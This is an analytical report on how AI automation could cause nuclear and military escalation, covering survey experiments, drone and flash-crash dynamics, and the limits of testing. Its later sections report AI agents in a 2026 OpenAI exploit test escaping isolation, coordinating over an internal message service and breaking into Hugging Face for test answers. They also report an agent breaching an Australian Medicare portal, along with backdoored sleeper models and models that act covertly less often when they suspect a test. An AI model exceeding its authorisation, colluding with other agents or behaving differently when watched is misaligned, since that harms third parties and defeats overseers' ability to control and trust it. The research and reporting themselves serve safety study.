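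Three experiments tested this with a story set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia, a member of NATO. President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the United Kingdom or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, British and American intelligence confirm that Russia has turned on an AI system that will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. The first experiment had 800 members of the British public. The second had about 1,060 and left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The third had 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who each read both versions in random order.

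In the first experiment, people who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the other version, and rated an accidental launch about 13 points more likely. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 per cent of the other group. The second experiment repeated most of these results, but the difference in willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

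The MPs reacted differently. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, and did not think an accident significantly more likely when a machine was in charge. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated. If automation made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in 50. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the unfamiliar system and preferred to avoid the worst outcome, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

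The later article by the same authors says that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Both effects appeared among the public in the first experiment. The MPs, who come closest to the people who would decide, were more willing to back down but did not find the threats more credible. The evidence that they were more willing to back down is also fairly thin, since it comes from one survey of 117 people, none of whom was in a real crisis.

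The story also supplied proof that the system was on, which a real coercer would find hardest to provide. A rival would know that a government that merely announced an automated launcher might be bluffing. Putin's threat also became more effective without any automation. In the first experiment, public support for defying him fell from 54 to 45 per cent when he moved from an ambiguous warning to an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Leaders could get part of the benefit from an explicit threat alone and keep control of their weapons, which most of them badly want to do.

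### Do secure states automate less?

Horowitz's main claim in his 2026 article is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could make escalation happen at machine speed. A state that is sure its submarines will survive gains little from an automatic trigger and can give more weight to the risk of malfunction, while one that expects to lose its leaders and most of its missiles in the first half-hour may accept an unreliable machine because the alternative looks worse.

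This is a theoretical prediction, because he says there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. The cases he mentions fit it reasonably well. Senior American officials, who trust their submarines, have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 offers some support for this, since it requires an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. The law does not specify whether officers or a machine would launch the strike.

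Russia is harder to explain, because it has one of the two largest arsenals in the world, much of which would probably survive a first strike, yet it has shown the most interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's conventional inferiority to the United States, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it is a different cause from fear of losing the arsenal in a first strike. McGuire suggests that Moscow automated because it did not trust its own people to use the weapons. Horowitz similarly says that autocrats may want fewer people between themselves and a launch. The Soviet Union both feared an attack on its leaders and distrusted its officers, so we cannot tell from Perimeter which mattered more.

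China and India are better evidence against the claim. Both have had far smaller arsenals than Russia or the United States, so they have had more reason to fear a disarming strike. Yet in peacetime they have typically kept warheads apart from launchers rather than ready for immediate launch. In 2024 China also joined the United States in saying that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A vulnerable state can evidently respond by hiding its weapons, building more of them or accepting the risk.

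In the scenario Horowitz and Schwartz used in their experiment, Russia has no need to fear for its second strike. It automates to win a confrontation, and a secure arsenal would help it do so because NATO could not escape the threat by destroying the weapons first. Confidence in a second strike may therefore make a state less tempted to automate for defence without making it less tempted to automate for coercion, and may even make it more so.

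The claim is more convincing as an explanation of why a frightened state might build something like Perimeter than as a general rule about who will use AI dangerously. China may provide a test. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a projection that its arsenal will grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. If Horowitz is right, China should become less interested in automated launch as its force becomes more secure, unless better American tracking makes China doubt that security again.

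## Machine actions that no government ordered

Even if people control every nuclear launcher, machines elsewhere can start a fight that no government ordered. Automated weapons on two sides, following rules that each side thought sensible, may respond to each other faster than their operators can intervene. An AI agent, software that pursues a goal through many steps without a person approving each one, may also go beyond what its owner authorised. Armed forces have published little about either problem, so the best evidence comes from a stock-market crash, wargames and the tests AI companies run on their own models.

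### Two drones with the same rule

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an autonomous system on border patrol that misinterprets warning shots and returns fire. The danger is greater if the other side has automated its patrols too.

Imagine that two rival navies send patrol drones into the same strait. Each navy has programmed its drone to answer any hostile act with the next step on this list:

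1. approach closely
2. jam the other drone's radio
3. fire warning shots
4. fire at the other drone
5. fire at the ship that launched it

Either admiral could defend this rule, because a drone following it never starts a fight and shows the rival that pressure will not work. Suppose drone B swerves to avoid a fishing boat, and drone A's software records a close approach. Two seconds later, A jams B's radio. B fires warning shots at four seconds, and A fires at B at six. B is damaged but still flying, and at eight seconds it fires at A's ship. An operator who needs 30 seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and take control would be far too late, and the jamming may have cut off B's operator.

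The exchange began with a small malfunction, A's misreading of the swerve. After that, both drones did what their navies had told them to, so the attack on the ship is mostly an unforeseen effect. Making one drone's responses milder might not prevent it. If B only matched A's last move, A would still add a step each time, and the exchange would reach the ships after 14 seconds instead of eight. It would stop escalating only if B responded one step lower. A's navy could also require human permission for anything beyond jamming. B would then go no further than warning shots, but A would be unable to defend itself if B did fire at it.

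The same problem arises when a response varies by degree. Suppose A answers with 1.5 times the force it receives. If its rival answers with 0.6 times the force it receives, each round multiplies the force by 0.9, and after ten rounds only about a third of it is left. If the rival answers with 0.8 times, each round multiplies the force by 1.2, and after ten rounds it is about six times its original level. A's engineers can't tell from their own software which will happen, because that depends on a setting the rival keeps secret.

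The first report to reach A's leaders would be that B had attacked a warship. In a crisis, that report would raise p, their estimate of the chance that B was about to launch a larger attack. If the ship was protecting missile submarines, the report could also make them more afraid of losing their second-strike capability.

### The flash crash of 2010

The usual comparison is with the American financial markets on 6 May 2010. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the day in a joint report that September. At 2.32 p.m. a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

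High-speed trading firms bought many of these contracts and soon began to sell them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Their trades raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster, even though few other buyers were left. The futures fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and then recovered. But the pause did not cover individual shares, and until about 3 p.m. some sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

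The causes are still in dispute. The exchange's owner denied that the fund manager's sale had caused the crash, and American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same market on that day and others. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The loop between the selling program and the trading volume resembles the drones because each firm could defend its own program, but the programs together produced a result that no firm wanted.

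Writers on autonomous weapons call the military equivalent of a flash crash a "flash war". The comparison is weakest on how the crash ended. One exchange handled both sides of every futures trade and could stop them all at once, but nobody has that control over two rival navies. The sinking of a ship also cannot be reversed the way a trade can be cancelled. The two navies could each program their drones to hold fire for a minute after the second exchange of fire, but a navy that did this alone would leave its drones exposed for that minute, and neither could easily check the other's software.

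War also has some physical limits that markets lack. Missiles take time to reach their targets, and a patrol drone may carry only two or four of them. A fight between drones could therefore end because they ran out of weapons, perhaps before either side had hit a ship. Automated cyber systems have no such limit, so a flash war seems more plausible between them than between drones. In the stock market, a pause in one place may not stop the trouble in another. Similarly, navies that halted their drones in the strait might still have programs attacking each other's networks.

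### Wargames with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND study by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, used a wargame to explore how autonomous forces might affect a conventional conflict. The players had crewed and uncrewed forces and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

The players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. This makes the escalation less surprising, because a setting that shows determination also leaves the government no time to back down. It resembles throwing away the steering wheel in Schelling's game of chicken, except that a rival cannot see a software setting. Lonergan's essay for Perry World House identifies the same trade-off. Autonomy may make a threat more credible, but deterrence also requires reassurance that a rival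 who complies will escape punishment. That reassurance is weak if the government cannot recall its machines, or if the rival doubts that it can.

Wong and her colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a conflict. In the drone example, B might fly away from A as a signal to de-escalate, but this would help only if A's programmers had enabled it to recognise a retreat.

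The study describes itself as exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often fast machines would escalate a real conflict. The people running a wargame must also decide how systems that do not yet exist would behave, so their expectations can influence the result. The game concerned conventional war and predates today's AI agents. It is useful mainly for showing that experienced people, given a choice, may give machines more autonomy during a confrontation.

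A later set of games gave much less reason to worry. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports crisis simulations from early 2023 that were designed as a randomised trial. Players faced a rival great power and were uncertain how far it had adopted AI. The level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. Players generally tried to combine several instruments of power, such as diplomacy and economic pressure.

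A randomised trial is stronger evidence than one exploratory game, but the two tested different things. The CSIS games measured what people choose when they are unsure about a rival's AI, so they provide little evidence about how two machines respond to each other before anyone has made a choice. Together, the studies suggest that the existence of AI may not frighten governments much, but its speed could still cause trouble once fighting starts.

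### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The systems in these examples followed their instructions. In the summer of 2026, agents from the American company OpenAI went beyond theirs.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-documented case. In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and meant to keep the models isolated from the internet, but the agents got online. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected credentials for other systems. Hugging Face reconstructed a log of more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

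The agents were looking for answers to the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but carried on because a published version of the test also checked how a model had obtained its answer. OpenAI's own version did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

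OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately, but from May onwards they left one another messages on an internal service, dividing up the work and passing on instructions. In its written reasoning, one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, and then a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of the four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident. Because the agents were exceeding their authority and also influencing one another, the two problems are hard to separate in practice.

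Some experts object to calling this attack unordered. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), points out that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the agents were following a prompt. He thinks talk of rogue AI takes some of the blame off the company. In the same article, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University calls the attack almost entirely self-directed and stresses that the agent apparently chose its own target. Both can be right, since OpenAI is responsible for the test conditions but nobody there decided to attack Hugging Face. A government targeted in this way would need the first fact to decide whom to hold responsible and the second to judge whether it was under attack.

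Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before the intrusion. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message service and some instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of this activity, and the company restarted its tests within days.

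Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first and announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but that it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked its own agents to Hugging Face the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI conference talk, reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's own analysis, according to The Record, a cyber-security news site.

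### The Australian Medicare portal

The other well-documented case involved a government. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past access restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the agent also wrote files onto an internal server, and that investigators are examining whether OpenAI's agents interacted with three other Australian systems. OpenAI says that the agent saw only aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, and that a review found no evidence of access to patient records.

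This agent had a much more ordinary task than the agents at Hugging Face, and nobody had asked it to exploit anything. The incident suggests that agents may break into other people's systems even when no company is testing their ability to do so.

Australia did not detect the breach. OpenAI learned of it in August, while reviewing its agents' activity after the Hugging Face incident. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, the company notified Australia on 10 September by emailing a general government mailbox. The message took five days to reach the national cyber security centre. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September.

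| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 10–13 July | June |
| Victim detected it | By 16 July | Did not detect it |
| OpenAI knew of its role | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI notified the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| First public notice | 16 July, by the victim | 24 September, by the victim |

OpenAI took more than a week to discover its part in one of two intrusions by its own agents, and more than a month to discover its part in the other. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the Australian breach as one of several recent ones by AI agents around the world, and possibly the first known case of an agent hacking a government website. Earlier cases may have gone unnoticed, since Australia learned of this one only because OpenAI reported it.

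Neither victim publicly treated the intrusion as an attack by a state. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement and blamed no country in its notice. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the intrusion "obviously unacceptable" and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. His government sought advice on whether there was an offence to refer to the police. Australia is also an American ally, the portal held no sensitive information, and OpenAI had already admitted responsibility by the time Canberra heard about the agent.

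### From a stray agent to a crisis between states

Suppose that the owner is a company in a rival country, the network carries nuclear orders, and the two governments are already in a confrontation. For a stray agent to cause an interstate crisis, the victim has to detect it, attribute it to someone, infer hostile intent and decide to respond. The 2026 incidents suggest how each step might go wrong.

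If the victim detects the intrusion before the AI's owner does, as at Hugging Face, the rival government will have nothing useful to say when the victim calls. It may not know that one of its companies is involved. OpenAI needed nine days to connect the first access to Hugging Face's servers with its own agents. A government worried about its nuclear command links might respond within hours.

Investigators may establish that an AI agent carried out an attack without knowing which model the agent ran on, as was the case for Hugging Face on 16 July. Identifying a publicly released model would not show who was using it, because anyone can run one. Finding a Chinese model behind an attack on an American network, for example, would be weak evidence that China had ordered the attack. If investigators do trace the agent to a company, they still have to find out whether a government was directing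 the company. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, warns that AI could make confident attribution impossible for some attacks, partly because an attacker could use it to spread disinformation about who was responsible.

States do use AI agents for espionage, which makes an innocent explanation for an intrusion harder to believe. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic said that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a campaign against 30 organisations. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that some experts doubted the operation was that autonomous. By Anthropic's account, people chose the targets and decided when to take the data. An investigator who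 saw only what the agents did on a victim's network might not be able to tell that campaign from an accident.

The victim also has to work out why somebody broke in. At Hugging Face, the agents divided their labour, told one another to hold and set deadlines, which could easily look from outside like the work of a disciplined human unit. They also collected credentials across several systems, as an intruder preparing for sabotage would. Investigators were unlikely to guess from what the agents took that they were trying to get a better score on a test. Motive is even harder to judge in military networks, because the access an intruder needs to read a system is often enough to disable it.

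A denial would do little to help. Suppose a government finds an agent in its nuclear command network during a crisis, and puts the chance that this is the start of an attack at 60 per cent and the chance of an accident at 40. The rival says it ordered nothing. An innocent government would always say so, but a guilty one might say so 95 per cent of the time. The chance of an attack is then

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4) ≈ 59 per cent.

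Now suppose the rival quickly hands over the company's records of what the agent did and why. If a guilty government could fake convincing records only one time in ten, the chance falls to

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) ≈ 13 per cent.

In the earlier example, the records would bring the estimate well below the 40 per cent threshold for striking first, whereas the denial would leave it above. But the rival can supply records only if the company has kept them, knows that they matter and is willing to show an adversary how its most advanced models work. A channel for reporting incidents, such as the one the United States and China have announced, could carry the records but could not help the company discover sooner that it was at fault.

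The victim's response could make matters worse. Disconnecting the affected network would protect the victim from the agent but might also cut the links to its own nuclear forces. The victim might also break into the rival's systems to find out what was happening, and the rival would then detect an intrusion that was deliberate. Generous and colleagues worry that AI-enabled activity below the level of open war could turn a minor crisis into a major one without passing through the usual intermediate stages. They add that the threat of retaliation may not influence a powerful AI system outside human control, so deterrence may make no sense against it. The agents of 2026 still had an owner, however, and governments can threaten an owner with fines, prosecution or the loss of its business. Such threats give the company a reason to prevent the next incident, but they cannot stop an agent that is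 already loose.

### Do cyber attacks lead to war?

The best reason to doubt this chain of events is that governments have rarely answered cyber operations with military force. The United States and Israel reportedly damaged Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, and Iran did not go to war over it. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world and, by a White House estimate, caused about $10 billion of damage. The United States and its allies responded with public blame, sanctions and criminal charges. NotPetya is an especially useful precedent because much of the damage fell on companies the attackers had probably not meant to hit.

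In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan explain this pattern by arguing that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation because they take time to prepare, have uncertain and usually limited effects, and often stay secret, so a government can ignore them without losing face. In survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019), Americans were also less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a physical attack that did the same harm.

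This is strong evidence about the kind of incident that has happened so far. If an agent opens files in a statistics portal, even a rival's, a diplomatic complaint is by far the most likely result. The evidence is weaker for nuclear command systems. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on nuclear command and control, and on warning systems, among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. Russia's published doctrine contains a similar condition. No publicly known cyber operation has tested these statements during a confrontation between nuclear-armed states.

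Past restraint may also be partly due to the attackers. People who plan cyber operations usually consider how the victim will react and avoid targets that might provoke a war. An agent searching for an answer has no such reason to stay out of a military network, unless its developers have trained it to avoid such networks or blocked its access. The record of past cyber operations is therefore a better guide to how victims behave than to which targets agents will reach.

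The risk of a serious crisis also depends on how many incidents occur. If one intrusion in 10,000 caused such a crisis, ten intrusions a year would cause one about once in a thousand years, but 10,000 a year would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one in any given year. Once stray agents are common, an unexplained intrusion is less likely to be the start of an attack, and leaders who know this should be slower to panic. But a government that did want to attack could then blame a company's agent, so its rival would have good reason to doubt a company that truthfully said its agent was responsible.

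## What testing can show before a system is fielded

Armed forces test new systems before relying on them, and thorough tests could catch many of the malfunctions and unauthorised actions described so far. But tests are much better at finding faults than at proving that none remain, especially in the rare events on which deterrence depends.

### Developmental and operational tests

In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system and its components meet their specifications. For a missile-launch classifier, they would measure the share of simulated launches it detects and how often it raises a false alarm. In operational testing, ordinary crews use the finished system on realistic missions while an opposing team tries to defeat it, and testers judge whether the crews can do their job. A classifier could meet every specification and still fail an operational test because tired officers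 misread its display. CNAS (2025) likewise warns that technical measures may not reflect how well an AI system performs in operations.

Operational tests often find serious faults. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), rated 4 of 11 systems as effective in the 2025 fiscal year (*FY 2025 Annual Report*, 2026). The share over the previous nine years was 53 per cent, but 11 systems are too few to show a decline. These figures cover all kinds of military equipment.

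The events that matter most for deterrence are the hardest to stage. Testers, like developers, have no recording of a mass nuclear attack, and may not know about a rival's newest weapons. They also can't make officers believe a war is starting without some risk that one of them will act on it. In November 1979 a test scenario reached NORAD's live display and caused a real alarm. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, accepts that live tests across all combat scenarios are "simply not feasible", and wants validated simulations to cover some of the scenarios that live tests can't.

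### How many trials are enough?

Suppose testers run n independent trials and the system never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

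p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 300 trials can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs.

Whether 30,000 trials are feasible depends on what counts as a trial. A warning sensor can be tested for peacetime false alarms over 30,000 ten-minute windows in under seven months, although neighbouring windows are not fully independent because they share the same weather and sunlight. Testing a system's behaviour in a nuclear crisis would require a crisis for each trial, which would take 30,000 years at one crisis a year.

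### Simulated crises and updated software

A computer can generate 30,000 simulated crises much faster, but they do not count as 30,000 independent draws from real ones. Designers usually write a few scenarios and vary the details. If a system misreads a scenario in one version, it will probably misread it in others. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of overlap. If each scenario appears in m versions, and results within a scenario have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth about

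n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 scenarios in 1,000 versions each and a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 runs are worth about 300. A clean record would then rule out failure rates above 1 per cent, not above 1 in 10,000. Language models need even more runs, because they can answer the same question differently each time.

Running more simulations cannot test a system in situations that the simulator never produces. If one in 20 real crises includes such a situation, and the system fails in half of those crises, it will fail in 2.5 per cent of real crises even if it has passed a million simulated ones.

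Each software update also weakens the earlier evidence. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that rapid changes to a system make it harder to generalise from any one test. *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) reports that the US Navy has shown it can update combat software during a deployment. In conventional software, engineers can sometimes prove that an edit does not affect the other parts, but retraining a neural network can change many of its weights at once, so any of its behaviour may change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that making an AI system more robust against one problem can worsen another.

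An update might have a 1 per cent chance of introducing a fault that makes the system fail one time in 100. On average, such an update would add 1 in 10,000 to the failure rate, which is as large as the rate that the original 30,000 trials were meant to rule out. Another 300 trials would probably reveal that fault, but would have only about a 6 per cent chance of revealing one that makes the system fail one time in 5,000.

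### Faults behind a good average

An average score can hide failures caused by distribution shift. If only 100 of the 10,000 images in a test set come from conditions like those of a war, a classifier that gets all 100 wrong and the rest right still scores 99 per cent. Testing can even cause such failures. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate parts of Europe. As engineers keep tuning it to do well there, it may get worse in the tropics while its score improves.

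Testers must also check whether confidence scores are well calibrated. The highest scores, which are the most likely to sway a leader, are the hardest to check. Testers would need about 3,000 outputs scored at 99.9 per cent, with no errors among them, to show that such outputs are wrong less than once in 1,000.

Specification gaming occurs when a system meets the stated measure of success but not the purpose behind it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a targeting system that learns to favour unimportant targets because they are easy to confirm. A warning classifier could similarly score well by never raising an alarm. If an attack occurs in one window out of every 100,000, it would be right 99.999 per cent of the time. Testers can catch this by counting missed attacks separately, but other cases are harder to spot. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were also pursuing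 a test score, in a way their developers had not intended.

Hidden tampering is harder to find because somebody has designed it to survive testing. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. If a trigger appeared by chance in one input in a million, 30,000 random tests would have only about a 3 per cent chance of including it. A competent saboteur would choose a trigger that never appears by chance. The rule of three cannot put a limit on this risk, because an enemy can decide when the failure occurs.

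### Models that recognise a test

Some language models can tell that they are probably being tested, and this can change how they behave. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, published the results of an attempt to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from users. They trained the models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Across a range of tests, covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

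The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. By altering that reasoning, the researchers found that a model acted covertly less often when it believed it was being tested than when it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests, and the study could not show how much would carry over to ordinary use.

Later models have made this harder to study. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. In early 2026 Apollo examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found no flagrant misbehaviour. It declined to give a formal assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without designing new experiments.

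These results concern language models, and there is no comparable evidence for a classifier that only sorts satellite images. A model may also suspect a test without writing so, which means the 13 per cent could be too low. The obvious worry for a military user is that a model will behave more cautiously in exercises than in a war. A model might also treat a real nuclear crisis as a game, because the crisis would resemble the many fictional ones in its training data. Touchent's study gives some reason for concern, since models that refused a direct question about launching a nuclear attack took part when the same choice was a move in a game.

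### Other sources of evidence

In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and search for inputs that make a system fail. A skilled team can find a weakness that random trials would almost never hit. But red-teaming does not give a failure rate, and a team that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places. The Pentagon wants to automate some of this work. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a request for software that would attack any contractor's model with hostile prompts, test it on a degraded network, and compare human–AI teams with people alone and AI alone.

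In a trial often called shadow mode, a new system receives real data but has no authority to act, and officers continue to rely on the old system. A warning classifier could run this way for a year and process more than 50,000 ten-minute windows of real rather than simulated data. However, almost all of that data would come from peacetime, and the trial would not show how officers react to the classifier's alarms. Shadow mode also works poorly for software agents, because a trial in which an agent cannot act does not show how it responds to the results of its actions.

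In staged fielding, a military first gives the system to a few units for tasks where failure would do little harm, then expands its use if the record is good. A fault that appears in one use out of 100 has a 95 per cent chance of showing up within about 300 uses, before most of the force depends on the system. But the first stages are the calmest, so the military learns least from them about how the system would behave in a crisis. Commanders may also learn to trust a system on easy tasks and carry that trust over to harder ones.

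Monitoring a system in use can reveal when its performance drifts or its inputs stop resembling the training data. Monitoring is most useful when the right answer soon becomes known, as it does for a suspected missile launch but often not for a forecast of a rival's intentions. In a crisis that lasts an hour, monitoring might detect a fault only after leaders have acted on the system's output.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For a learned filter on one warning satellite, the main claim might be that the filter will not cause officers to overlook an attack. Supporting claims could be that the raw satellite data still reach the command post and that the radar software shares no code or training data with the filter. Reviewers then look for reasons to reject each claim.

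The argument in a safety case can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If two independent checks each miss no more than one attack in 100, both will miss the same attack no more than once in 10,000. Testers would need about 300 trials of each check without a miss, instead of 30,000 of the pair. But this calculation is valid only if the checks are independent. If a shared flaw makes both miss the same attack even once in 1,000, the combined miss rate is more than ten times the one claimed. Reviewers can see in a safety case where the argument assumes independence, but someone still has to find evidence for it.

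### The standard in nuclear engineering

Engineers who build protective equipment for dangerous plants set the required reliability in advance. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) reproduces a widely used scale of safety integrity levels. The table's last column applies the rule of three to each level's maximum failure rate.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Failure-free trials required |
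|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

Nuclear engineers can't stage 30,000 reactor accidents to test a safety system either. They use designs simple enough to analyse, and they add a second system that works differently. The British power station Sizewell B, for example, has a computerised system for shutting down the reactor and another built from simpler hardware without software. A large neural network is much harder to analyse than either system.

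Khlaaf and West argue that developers are holding AI to weaker thresholds than those set in the nuclear age. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who had worked on the atomic bomb. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate a risk and public institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of one death per 10,000 people a year and a design target of one in 100 million. AI companies largely set their own thresholds, often without numbers. Khlaaf and West object to claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined the catastrophe or its acceptable probability.

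Khlaaf and West think AI companies have weakened the meaning of established terms. "Red-teaming" once meant staging an attack to test whether an organisation could detect and respond to an intruder. In AI it often means prompting a model until it produces something harmful, with no particular use in mind. They say that Google DeepMind similarly treats safety cases as a source of safety targets, whereas engineers use them to show that a system meets targets set beforehand. They blame a supposed arms race with China for making these lower standards seem acceptable.

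Their argument is persuasive about who should set the threshold and what a developer has to prove. It is less helpful in deciding whether to replace an existing system, partly because they reject average human performance as a benchmark, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Cold War warning systems did not meet the highest standards themselves, as their false alarms showed. It therefore seems reasonable to judge a model that only adds a check by whether officers do better with it than without it. A model that replaces existing checks should meet a stricter standard.

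The scale is also hard to apply to advice. A reactor's shutdown system either works when needed or fails, but nobody can count how often an assessment of a rival's intentions has worked. CSET recommends leaving questions about intentions to people and using AI for narrower ones. It also wants senior decision-makers to take part in testing so that they can recognise failures.

### The Pentagon's test rules and test staff

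US testing policy is strictest for the kind of AI that testers understand best. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (December 2024) requires operational testers to keep a separate set of test data that developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. Testers must also evaluate the model together with the people and equipment around it. But the manual as issued excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by rewards for good results) until test methods for them mature, so it does not cover language models that summarise intelligence or draft options for a commander. The 2025 guidebook also leaves a fuller treatment of both for later editions.

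The Pentagon has since put more weight on speed. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for adopting frontier models within 30 days of their release and lets a new board waive testing requirements not set by law. At 1,000 trials a day, a computer could complete 30,000 in that time, but crews could not. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Congress's defence act for 2026 provides for a team to develop a common standard for assessing AI models. DOT&E also plans to overhaul its manuals.

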